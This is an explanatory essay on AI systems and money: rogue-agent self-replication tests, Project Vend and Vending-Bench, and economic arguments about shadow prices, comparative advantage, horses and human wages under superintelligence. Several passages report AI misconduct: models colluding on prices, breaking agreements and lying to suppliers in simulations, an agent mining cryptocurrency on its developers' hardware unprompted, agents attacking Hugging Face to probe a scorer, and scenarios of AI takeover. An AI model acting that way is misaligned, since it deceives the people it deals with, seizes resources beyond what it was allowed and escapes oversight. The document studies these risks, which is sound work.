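METR (2024) analysed how rogue agents might copy themselves across the internet and found no decisive barrier to their reaching a scale equivalent to thousands or millions of human workers. Its researchers had at first expected a shortage of revenue to limit such agents, but came to think that even fairly weak ones could earn a lot. They estimated that rogue agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of the market for business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending them money. The estimate indicates the size of the market but doesn't show that an AI could win that share against banks, police and rival criminals.

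Researchers have since begun to measure some of the necessary skills. AISI's RepliBench is a set of 20 tests of what an AI would need to do to copy itself across the internet, such as passing the identity checks that financial companies require and buying computing from a cloud provider. AISI found that on 11 of these tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The leading models were best at getting money and computing and worse at copying themselves onto the new machines and staying there, so money was not their main obstacle.

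The tests are simpler than the real tasks, and a real attempt would have to succeed at several stages in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages would get through all of them about 13 per cent of the time. Newer models have probably improved on these scores.

An AI also has to keep the money it gets, and running a shop is a fair test of whether it can. For *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius, as they named it, could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers and set prices. They told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to the part of its instructions quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's blog post, *Project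 Vend*.

The shop lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* recounts how employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. An AI good at persuasion could get things from people without paying, but in this case people persuaded the AI to give things away.

In the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer Claude models, gave it customer-tracking software and added another agent as its chief executive. The business expanded to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and Anthropic reports that it largely eliminated loss-making weeks. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that nobody can say which change helped most, because Anthropic made them together. The business was still small. AllMind AI's summary, *Project Vend*, mentions $408.75 of revenue in one day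 and $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000. The Decoder reports that Claudius still ran into legal problems and that people could manipulate it.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, which makes it easier to compare models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and deals with hostile suppliers and late deliveries. The model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. It starts each run with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, and it goes bankrupt after missing ten days' fees.

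In a test that Andon Labs published in summer 2026, three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This figure isn't comparable with the scores of models that ran a business alone, because the three models were competing for customers.

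*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that the winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price and then undercut them, while Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*. The models may have behaved worse because they could tell that the customers and suppliers weren't real. Even so, an employer who rewards an AI only for its bank balance should not assume that it will earn the money honestly.

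Some agents now handle real money and goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of employees. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona, an agent Andon Labs put in charge of a shop, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, though it accepted a loss on one event for publicity. An agent called Lobstar Wilde, with its own cryptocurrency wallet, mistakenly sent away about $250,000 worth of tokens, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

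People are also giving agents more ways to spend. AISI classified more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let an agent transfer assets or make trades, rather than only read and analyse data. AISI did not check whether the tools worked as their publishers claimed.

METR's view that fairly weak agents could find ways to make money has more support than it had in 2024, at least for small businesses that people set up and supervise. But Claudius had customers who knew it was an AI and an employer that wanted it to succeed. Making money would be much harder for a rogue AI, which would have to keep its accounts open and its suppliers willing to deal with it while its former operator and the police tried to stop it.

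### Whether any AI has sought money unprompted

Claudius pursued profit because Anthropic and Andon Labs told it to, and it would presumably have tried to give the stock away if they had told it to do that instead. An AI that wanted money for its own ends would seek it when its task didn't require any, or hide some from its operator. It would also spend it on things that neither the task nor the operator called for.

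One exchange in Project Deal looks a little like this. An employee told their agent it could buy itself one gift for under $5, and it offered $3 for nineteen ping-pong balls. But the agent was using the employee's money with permission, and the employee had practically asked it to want something. The choice may show a preference, or it may only be a playful response to an unusual instruction.

A better candidate is an AI agent that, according to *Let It Flow* (2025), mined cryptocurrency on its developers' hardware during training without being asked. The team, which is linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, calls this an "instrumental side effect" of training the agent to use tools. That could mean the agent wanted the coins to help with its task, or only that training had produced a useless habit. The team says the task did not require the mining, and gives no motive for it.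 The team also does not report that the agent spent anything or tried to.

It isn't certain which model was responsible. The team was training a model called ROME, but it describes the incident in a passage about preparing training data, some of which came from other models, including Claude. The agent may not have been to blame. A reader commenting on *sfv's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, suggested that it had installed malicious software, because part of what the team saw would help an outside attacker far more than an agent already on the servers.

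A later social media post, which readers took to be Alibaba's reply, gave another explanation. It described a model that was investigating unusual activity on a server and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create something suspicious to find, with no effect outside its test environment. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which the mining took computing power away from training and raised costs. Axios and The Block covered the incident in March 2026, but they reported the team's claims without independently confirming them.

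Mining would also have been an odd way for the agent to get more computing, because it turns computing into money, and the agent could have used the hardware it already had. Mining makes sense for an agent that needs something its hardware can't provide, such as a service from another company, but nothing in the paper suggests what that might have been. If the team's account is correct, an AI turned its operator's resources into something like money without being told to, though it is unknown whether the AI had any use for the money.

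A larger incident in 2026 gives less sign that AIs want money. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It reports that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how an automated scorer would judge their work. Greenblatt's summary of the findings also lists solutions to particular tasks, shared infrastructure and login credentials among their reasons for joining, but does not mention money. The investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete, but the stated reasons make sense without a desire for money. Nobody was selling the details of the scorer, so most of the agents could not have bought what they wanted. The high scores that Redwood Research suggests giving to AIs might have tempted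 them more than a wage.

No one has yet clearly shown an AI seeking money for its own ends. The lack of a clear case is weak evidence about what AIs want, because an AI with its own ends might have little reason to seek money while its operator supplies its computing, electricity and repairs. Observing an agent that ran for months outside its operator's control and had to pay for its own servers would be a better test.

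## Whether money keeps a use once an AI no longer needs people

A self-sufficient AI could build its own servers and power stations instead of paying to use other people's, so it might eventually stop wanting money.

Money would still be useful to an AI on the day it became self-sufficient. The AI might be able to make chips and still find it cheaper to buy them from a factory that people run. It would also need land, which people own. As long as courts, police and armies could stop it from taking what it wanted, it would have a reason to buy. Money loses its use only when the AI can make each thing it needs for less than people charge, or can take it without fearing anyone's response. A self-sufficient AI that people could still shut down might keep paying for things for years.

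Dollars would also stop being useful as savings. An AI too strong for any court to restrain would not need a court-enforced bank balance to get goods. If it expected this, it would spend its dollars while they could still buy something useful, so a promise to pay it in twenty years might do little to keep it honest.

A self-sufficient AI might still want something only people can supply. Suppose its training left it wanting letters handwritten by living people, and robot imitations wouldn't satisfy it. If it wants a million letters a year and people charge $5 each, it needs $5 million a year, which it could earn by selling electricity. Dollars would still be useful to it, but it would have no reason to hold more than the letters cost. It could also pay in electricity or vouchers for electricity. If people trusted the vouchers enough to trade them with one another, the vouchers would be money,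 which the AI would issue rather than earn. And if letters written under threat satisfied the AI just as well, it might not pay at all.

### Prices without money

An AI with nobody to pay still has to decide how to use what it has. Suppose a single AI controls 100 units of energy and has two projects, a paperclip factory and a search for iron ore. If it gives x units to the factory and y to the search, the value it gets is

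10√x + 20√y, where x + y = 100.

Because of the square roots, one more unit adds less as a project grows: about 5/√x in the factory and about 10/√y in the search. If these amounts differed, the AI could do better by moving energy to the project where it added more, so under the best plan they are equal:

5/√x = 10/√y, which gives y = 4x.

The factory therefore gets 20 units and the search gets 80. The total value is about 223.6, compared with 212.1 for an even split. One more unit of energy would be worth about 1.12 (5/√20) in either project.

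The AI can use that number to judge new projects. A third project that would use 5 units of energy is worthwhile only if it produces a value of more than about 5.6, so the AI can reject one that would produce 4 without working out the whole plan again. The value of one more unit would rise to about 1.58 if the energy supply fell to 50 units, and would fall to about 0.56 if the supply grew to 400. The number is an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a unit of energy, and the AI can calculate it without a currency or a trading partner.

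Economists call such numbers shadow prices. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich came across them in the late 1930s while working out how a factory could get the most output from its resources. The Nobel Prize's 1975 *Award ceremony speech* describes them as by-products of his calculations. Tjalling Koopmans, who shared that year's economics prize with him, explained in his Nobel lecture that the best plan comes with a shadow price for every resource, intermediate good and final product. In a discussion in the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, an economist named Schneider told Koopmans that he understood shadow prices as prices that firms calculate for internal deliveries and that nobody pays on a market.

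Friedrich Hayek, a critic of central planning, imagined a single mind that knew everything about a small, self-contained economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that even this mind could manage scarce resources only by giving each one a number that reflected its importance to the whole plan. A superintelligence that had taken over the world would be in much the same position. It could abolish money, but unless it had more energy than it could use, it would still need something like a price for energy.

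### Whether one planner could replace a market

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) trace the argument over central planning back to Ludwig von Mises. He claimed in 1920 that an economy without private ownership of factories and machines would have no market prices for them, so planners could not use them efficiently. Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising a price when goods ran short and lowering it when they piled up. Hayek did not think anyone could run a real economy this way.

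Hayek replied that the planners would not know enough. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and changes quickly, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. People on the spot know these things, but the statistics that reach a central office leave them out. Markets let people act on such knowledge without anyone having to collect it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and buyers use less of it, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

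W. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell later proposed that a modern computer could plan an economy in detail using physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel, instead of money. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which also defends planning in physical units, claims that even opponents now accept that computation should not be an obstacle. But it concedes that Hayek's objection still stands, because a planner might not know what to compute.

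*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computerised planner with simulated markets in invented economies of 150 industries. The planner did better than both kinds of market on a scale that combines unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other failings. Its average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for a more sophisticated one. However, the planner knew how much each industry needed from the others, and the market's firms did not use this information. In one typical economy, about 41 per cent of industries had no firms. Fernández Salguero concludes that the results don't show that planning works better in practice.

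Hayek's objection may also apply less to a superintelligence than to a government. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) notes that he and Mises were writing about human policymakers, not an all-knowing being. A superintelligence would not be all-knowing either, but it could put a sensor on every machine and a copy of itself in every ship. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to favour central control because it turns local know-how into data that a head office can use and lets the head office process far more data.

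They compare a head office that owns everything with two local managers who own their own shops. Central direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and a manager working alone could achieve a share α of the value that the same effort has in partnership with the head office. Central ownership is sure to do better if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could achieve a fifth of the value alone, for example, central direction would have to raise the value by more than 60 per cent. In a version with many managers, the threshold doubles if the head office can keep track of only half the shops, so greater processing power makes central ownership more attractive. The α term accounts for managers trying harder when they own their shops. Copies of an AI that all shared its goal would not need that incentive, so the case for central control would be stronger for them than for a chain of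 cafés.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as well spread control out. For example, AI could give a café owner the head office's know-how in marketing and supply chains, so that the owner no longer needed the head office. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms can support large conclusions about Hayek and command economies. His doubt is reasonable, but his examples are of people using AI as a tool under human control, so we can learn little from them about an AI that owned every café.

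Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that even an economy run entirely by AIs might leave some decisions to local machines. A signal takes minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a machine on Mars sometimes has to act before it can ask for instructions. But a single AI could handle this without trade. It could send its copy on Mars a list of shadow prices to use in deciding what to build. If the copy wanted exactly what the original did, neither would have to pay the other.

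### Money among AIs

AIs with different goals would have more reason to trade. Suppose one AI has spare energy and wants chips, a second has chips and wants land, and a third has land and wants energy. No two of them can make a direct swap that suits both. If all three accept tokens that the first AI will redeem for energy, the first can use them to buy chips from the second, the second can use them to buy land from the third, and the third can redeem them. The tokens would work as money even though no humans use them.

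Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, worked out how programs in a computer system could trade computing resources. Programs would bid for processor time and pay rent for memory, and the system would evict any program that nobody wanted enough to cover its rent. If one person owned the machine and all the programs, the currency would only circulate inside the machine. Running this market would use some computing power, but its accounts might help the owner allocate the rest.

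They did not expect markets to replace command completely. Every sale takes some negotiation and bookkeeping, and for very small transactions that effort would outweigh the benefit. They therefore expected small programs to form groups like firms and trade mainly with programs outside their group. A group of AIs might do the same, with central planning inside each AI and trade between them.

Machines that distrusted one another would also need to know that payments were real. Miller and Drexler suggested that machines both sides trusted could act as banks, and they expected several local currencies to develop rather than a single standard. Cryptocurrencies have since shown that parties who distrust one another can keep shared accounts without a bank. But these accounts record only who owns the tokens. The AI that promised energy could still refuse to deliver it, so the tokens would keep their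 value only if the other AIs could punish it or refuse to deal with it again.

There is a little evidence that AI agents will trade without being told to. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had limited resources and had to use energy to keep running. The agents began to exchange resources, support one another temporarily and negotiate over opportunities, all without explicit economic instructions. But if they learned from human writing, they may just have been copying people, and AIs with less human-like habits might share or fight over energy in other ways.

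### An AI that cannot trust what it builds

A single AI might also need accounts if it could not be sure that its copies and sub-agents would keep its goal. Its copy on Mars might learn different things over the years and come to want different things. Miller and Drexler describe a similar problem in ordinary computers. Some systems divide processor time equally among programs, so a program can get a larger share by starting more programs. A sub-agent that cared too much about its own task could do the same by copying itself. If the AI gave it a fixed budget instead, its copies would have to share that budget. The budget would work like money among the sub-agents, but it would have value only while the AI honoured it.

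A budget offers little protection against a sub-agent strong enough to ignore it. The economist Joshua Gans bases an unusually hopeful argument on this danger. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a model of a "jungle" in which the stronger agent can take everything the weaker one has. He puts a paperclip maximiser with no power of its own into this jungle and makes two assumptions:

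1. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs that specialise in particular goals.
2. To gain power, it must therefore employ an AI that specialises in gaining power.

Gans says an agent has a control problem if it switches on another agent that has different interests, is stronger, and wants more resources than its creator and everyone weaker hold. People would have this problem with a powerful paperclip maximiser, which would have the same problem with an AI that specialised in power. The specialist would use everything it seized, including the maximiser's resources, to gain more power. The maximiser would end up with no paperclips, when it could have made some without the specialist, so Gans concludes that it would leave the specialist off. It would still be willing to employ AIs that did research, because they would have no power to take its resources. Without the specialist,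 the maximiser would have to get its resources by voluntary trade, so humans could not be worse off because of it.

If Gans is right, even a superintelligence could have a lasting use for money. He considers two objections. The first is that the maximiser might be clever enough to give the specialist the goal of seizing resources and handing them over. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had finished, so it might go on gathering power and refuse to switch itself off. The second is that an AI could gain power by improving itself, without creating a separate agent that might betray it. Gans says he can't settle whether this is possible, and accepts that the original danger returns if it is.

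His conclusion also assumes the maximiser is sure the specialist would betray it. Suppose it could make a billion paperclips by trading, a trillion if a loyal specialist seized everything for it, and none if the specialist betrayed it. A maximiser of expected paperclips would then switch the specialist on whenever the chance of loyalty was above one in a thousand. It might also take the risk if it expected a rival to build a specialist first. The argument is more convincing for an AI that already has most of what it wants, because it would have more to lose from betrayal than to gain from loyalty.

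Voluntary trade can also leave people outside the trade worse off. If a paperclip maximiser bought most of a country's electricity, the sellers would gain, but everyone else would face higher bills.

### People outside the AIs' economy

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues classify economies of AI agents partly by how separate they are from the human economy. They think current trends are leading to a vast agent economy that is highly permeable, meaning closely connected to the human one. This is plausible while people own the agents and the servers and supply much of what the agents buy. It would be less likely if AIs came to own their own power stations and chip factories.

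People could lose their place in an AI economy without anyone banning them from it. If AIs set their prices in energy tokens, someone with a million dollars could buy tokens only from a seller who wanted dollars. If no AI wanted anything that dollars could buy, the million dollars would buy no energy, though it might still buy bread from a neighbour. Money would be a poor indicator of whether AIs will take control from people, because both could still be using it long after people had lost control. An opinion piece in the Ugandan newspaper Daily Monitor on whether AI will kill off money suggests instead that it is an ideal indicator.

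People could take part if they owned something the AIs wanted and the AIs respected their ownership. The owner of a power station could rent it out for tokens, and a shareholder in an AI company could receive some of its profits. Gans suggests that AIs might uphold property rights because they would gain more from the protection of those rights than from violating them. But AIs could respect one another's property without respecting people's, especially if people could do little to defend it. A person who owned nothing the AIs recognised could earn tokens only by working for the AIs, if the AIs had any use for human work.

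## Whether comparative advantage would protect humans

AIs might have a use for human work even if they were better than people at all of it. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is more productive at everything. In his example, which *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* recounts, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine. Portugal needs only 170, and both countries still do better by trading. Yudkowsky argues that the theorem does not guarantee that humans could always earn a living from AIs, although some people conclude that they could, however capable the AIs became. He explains the theorem with a simpler example.

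### Ricardo's theorem

Two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster.

| | Hours for 10 hotdogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hotdogs and 8 on buns, while Sylvania spends 30 and 20. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, which takes 16 + 9 = 25 hours. Sylvania makes no buns and spends 45 hours making 45 hotdogs. Freedonia then gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, and each country has 30 of each.

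Trade saves work because the countries have different opportunity costs. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the 36 minutes it takes to make a hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the hour it takes. Sylvania therefore has a comparative advantage in hotdogs, meaning that it gives up fewer buns to make each one than Freedonia does. Freedonia has a comparative advantage in buns. If they trade two buns for each hotdog, Freedonia gets a hotdog for 32 minutes of work instead of 36, and Sylvania spends 60 minutes making a hotdog to get buns that would have taken it 80. Over 15 hotdogs, Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

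The general proof is short. Let a hotdog take Freedonia h hours and a bun b hours, let them take Sylvania H and B hours, and let a hotdog sell for p buns. Freedonia gains by buying hotdogs if p × b is less than h. Sylvania gains by selling them if p × B is more than H. Both are true when

H/B < p < h/b.

In the example, p can be anything between 1.5 and 2.25. If H/B were the larger ratio, the countries would swap roles. So whenever the two ratios differ, there are prices at which both countries can get the same goods for less work than they could alone. If the ratios are equal, for instance because Freedonia is exactly twice as fast at both goods, neither country gains from trade.

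The proof holds however large Freedonia's lead is. If Freedonia became a million times faster at making both goods, it would still give up 2.25 buns for each hotdog it made, and both countries could still gain by trading at two buns per hotdog. This is why the theorem seems to give people facing a superintelligence a reason for hope.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem of comparative advantage compares trade with self-sufficiency, so it assumes that each side can refuse to trade and be left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* changes Ricardo's example so that the dictator of England has conquered Portugal. The dictator would still put each country to work on what it does relatively best, because that produces the most cloth and wine. Whether the Portuguese would benefit depends on what the dictator wants for them. They could not refuse and go back to making their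 own cloth and wine, because they would face death if they stopped working.

Even without conquest, people can also lose the option of living on their own. Sylvania can refuse a bad price for hotdogs because it has ovens and wheat fields and can bake its own buns. If its farmers sold their fields to Freedonia one by one, each for a fair price, their grandchildren would have to accept whatever Freedonia offered for hotdogs. Most people today own no farmland and could not feed themselves if employers stopped hiring them.

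Yudkowsky's main objection is that the calculation assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. The example treats Sylvania's workers as a supply of hours that needs no upkeep and takes up no space. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If using Sylvania's land for its own purposes would save Freedonia three, it would be better off with the land and no Sylvanians. Yudkowsky compares this to Europeans arriving in the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than their land.

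He writes that Ricardo's law doesn't say Europe could get richer by trading peacefully and leaving the Native Americans their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* corrects him, noting that the theorem does imply Europe could gain from peaceful trade but leaves open whether it could gain more by taking the land. The correction makes his argument clearer, since someone can accept Ricardo's theorem and still expect a superintelligence to take the land.

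Finally, a trade has to save more time or resources than it takes to arrange. If Freedonia were a million times faster, making all its hotdogs and buns would take it less than a tenth of a second, and trade would save it about four thousandths of a second. It would lose by trading if it spent even one second agreeing on a price. A contract for ten years' supply would spread that second over more hotdogs, but the gain on each one would still be tiny.

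In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, Steve Newman, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person. People also make more mistakes, which matters when the job uses something valuable. Few patients would want a human surgeon if an AI had a better success rate, and few companies would let a person drive their van if an AI drove better. One reader answered that people would still get work because the AIs would all be busy with nuclear fusion and curing diseases, and nobody could afford to hire them for anything else. This is a good answer for jobs in which mistakes do little harm, such as sorting old photographs, but a weak one for surgery.

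### A wage that does not cover upkeep

Even when all these assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't show that trade pays enough to live on. Suppose an AI can do a person's daily work with 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity, and there are plenty of computers to run it on. No employer would pay the person more than the price of 1 kWh, because the AI would be cheaper. Yudkowsky notes that a human runs on about 100 watts, which comes to 2.4 kWh a day. Even if people could turn electricity into food without loss, the wage would buy at most about 42 per cent of the energy the worker's body uses.

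The worker is still better off with the job than without it. Someone with no other income gets 1 kWh a day instead of nothing, and someone who already receives 1.4 kWh from savings or relatives has just enough to survive. Ricardo's theorem therefore holds in this example, even though the worker with no other income starves. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that, for today's workers, comparative advantage doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

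The wage could be higher if computers were scarce. An employer who uses an AI has to pay for the hardware as well as the electricity, so

highest possible wage = cost of the AI's electricity + rent for the AI's hardware.

In this example, the worker can live on the wage only if the hardware rents for more than the value of 1.4 kWh a day. If other businesses would pay 20 kWh a day for the same hardware, an employer might pay a person up to 21 kWh to do the work instead. But if anyone could build another computer for 3,650 kWh and it lasted ten years, competition would lower the rent to about 1 kWh a day. The highest possible wage would then be 2 kWh, which is too little to live on. Much of the argument about human wages therefore depends on how scarce AI hardware will be.

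### What happened to horses

Horses are the usual historical example of workers replaced by machines, but for a long time new technology increased the demand for their work. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that a horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, so some observers expected Britain to need far fewer horses. Instead, cheaper transport led people to move many more goods. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach business. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But horses carried passengers and goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

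The internal combustion engine could do nearly everything that horses did. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark (quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems, *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*). Clark writes that there was always a wage at which all of them could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. In the United States, the number of horses and mules on farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958, according to the Department of Agriculture report *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

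*Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse has a comparative advantage but still isn't worth keeping. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or carry 5 ton-miles of goods, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or carry 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of transport and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If a farmer has three acres to plough, letting the horse do one of them frees the tractor to carry an extra 10 ton-miles. At 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds $1 a day to the farm's income. If it costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it.

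Horse numbers fell even though machines made feed cheaper, with the price of hay halving between 1910 and 1930. Horses also needed stables, vets and their owners' time, none of which became much cheaper. Their feed also took up good land. The transport magazine Access (2007) cites a British farmer's calculation that each horse ate the produce of five acres, enough to feed six to eight people. Similarly, AI could make food and clothes cheaper and still leave people unable to afford rent if data centres and solar farms were bidding for the same land.

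The saying that cars sent horses to the glue factory is only partly true. According to Csorba's figures, inspected slaughterhouses killed only 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940. The share rose to almost half by 1956, and most of the meat became dog and cat food. Many farmers kept horses they hardly needed. About a third of American farms still used horses or mules for field work in 1956, but two-thirds of those farms worked them for fewer than ten days that year. Owners' affection, which had nothing to do with what the horses produced, probably helped keep them alive.

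Unlike people, horses never traded with anyone, and they couldn't refuse to work or own the tractors that replaced them. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* therefore argues that what happened to horses is not a counterexample to Ricardo's theorem, because the theorem never applied to them. This is fair, but it would not reassure people who ended up in the same position.

The comparison between workers and horses also has a poor record as a forecast. The economist Wassily Leontief used it in 1966 to warn about human workers, but since 1982 American unemployment has mostly stayed well below that year's level. These failed predictions show only that machines have not yet replaced everything a worker does, and they may still do so. Someone who forecast the end of horses in 1830 would also have been wrong for seventy years, and even in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules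 and no tractor.

### Whether computing power stays scarce

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day be better than people at everything. He thinks people could still have well-paid work, because computing power will always be limited and human brains and muscles don't use any of it.

In Smith's example, an AI doctor using a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, so the AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient. Smith adds that if AI made everyone very rich, people might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* likewise argues that humans will keep a role because they are limited by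 time and AIs by computing power.

The example works only if nobody can get more computing power at a reasonable price. Suppose another unit cost $500. An AI appointment would then be worth $500 more than it cost, while a human appointment would be worth only $200 even if the human worked for free. The human would lose the job even though the AI had not become any better at medicine.

Smith's readers made similar objections, and he replied that no amount of computing power would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argued that more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more AI, and the opportunity cost of diverting AI from its best use therefore rises. He is right that computing power would always have some opportunity cost. But if companies can keep adding computers, they will do so until another computer earns only what it costs to build and run. The wage formula then depends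 on the price of things like energy and land, which people need too.

Smith recognises this danger. He writes that energy is not a limit specific to AI, and that if people could create more computing power simply by using more energy, it could be profitable to starve humans to run more AIs. He thinks governments would probably prevent this, and he doubts that energy will be the only limit. He cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not risen in the same way, so other bottlenecks must make chip factories expensive, and those might keep AI scarce without taking anything from people.

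In emails he published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman asked why a planetary overlord who cared only about material wealth would feed humans. The overlord could instead spend the resources needed to feed them on more chip factories, which would soon repay the cost. Even if Rock's Law made each new generation of factory too expensive, the overlord could build more of the previous kind. Smith agreed about the factories and compared the situation to the textbook case in which one person is born owning everything and everyone else starves.

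The two eventually agreed on most of the economics. People would have plenty of work if something limited the resources going into AI, whether a natural bottleneck or a legal cap on data centres' energy use. People could also live without jobs if governments shared out the wealth, for instance by nationalising natural resources and paying everyone a dividend. If neither happened and AI replaced every human skill, a potentially large part of the population would be destitute. When Smith republished his essay in 2026, he described it as an argument for some kind of limit on data centres.

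They still differ over how far computing power can grow. Smith thinks it may keep growing yet remain scarce, because chips are hard to make in ways that more energy wouldn't fix. Newman doubts that any serious natural limit will last, since whoever profits from AI will keep investing to remove it. The earlier example shows why this matters. If AI hardware rented for 20 kWh a day, people could live well on their wages. But if supply then grew so much faster than demand that the rent halved every two years, the rent would fall below 1.4 kWh a day in under eight years, and wages would no longer cover the energy people's bodies used.

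Neither man's solution would help much against a misaligned AI that has taken over. A cap on data centres needs a government that can enforce it, and Smith's essay assumes throughout that humans own the AIs. He worries, among other things, that AI might come to own the means of production itself. Newman's overlord is a closer model of a misaligned superintelligence, and Smith offered no purely economic reason for it to keep people alive.

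### Whether human labour would keep enough value

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, predicts wages with a standard formula for an economy's output. L is the amount of labour, K is the amount of capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology:

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ.

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is

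wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ.

Barnett treats AIs that can do every human job as additional labour. Suppose that output depends on labour raised to the power 0.6 and capital raised to the power 0.3, and that AI multiplies the labour supply by 100. If nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 16 per cent of its old level, because far more workers share the same factories. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage is about 63 per cent of its old level. It remains lower because the two exponents add up to less than 1, which reflects a fixed supply of something else, such as land. Technology would then have to make the economy about 58 per cent more productive to restore the old wage.

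He argues that AIs could multiply much faster than capital, since the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years while doubling America's railways would be a huge job. But AIs would also speed up construction and research, so he thinks wages could rise for many years after AIs arrive. His pessimism is mainly about the long run. If productivity grew by even 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10 to the power of 129, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Technology must therefore stop improving at some point, while AIs could keep multiplying until land and energy ran short.

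In an economy without AI, starvation eventually stops wages from falling, because a smaller population makes labour scarce again. AIs would remove that floor, since they could keep working for wages too low to feed a human. Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These are his own judgements, not results of the formula, which could produce almost any forecast depending on how quickly technology improves.

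In *What About The Horses?* (2025), Maxwell Tabarrok objects to treating AIs simply as more workers. That would be correct only if an AI replaced the same number of people in every job, so that one able to do the work of ten programmers could also do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Tabarrok thinks engines came close to meeting this condition with horses, because they were about 100 times better at everything horses did. AIs will probably be uneven, perhaps matching 1,000 programmers but only two economists. Even people with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes, and AIs differ from people much more than those two groups differ from each other.

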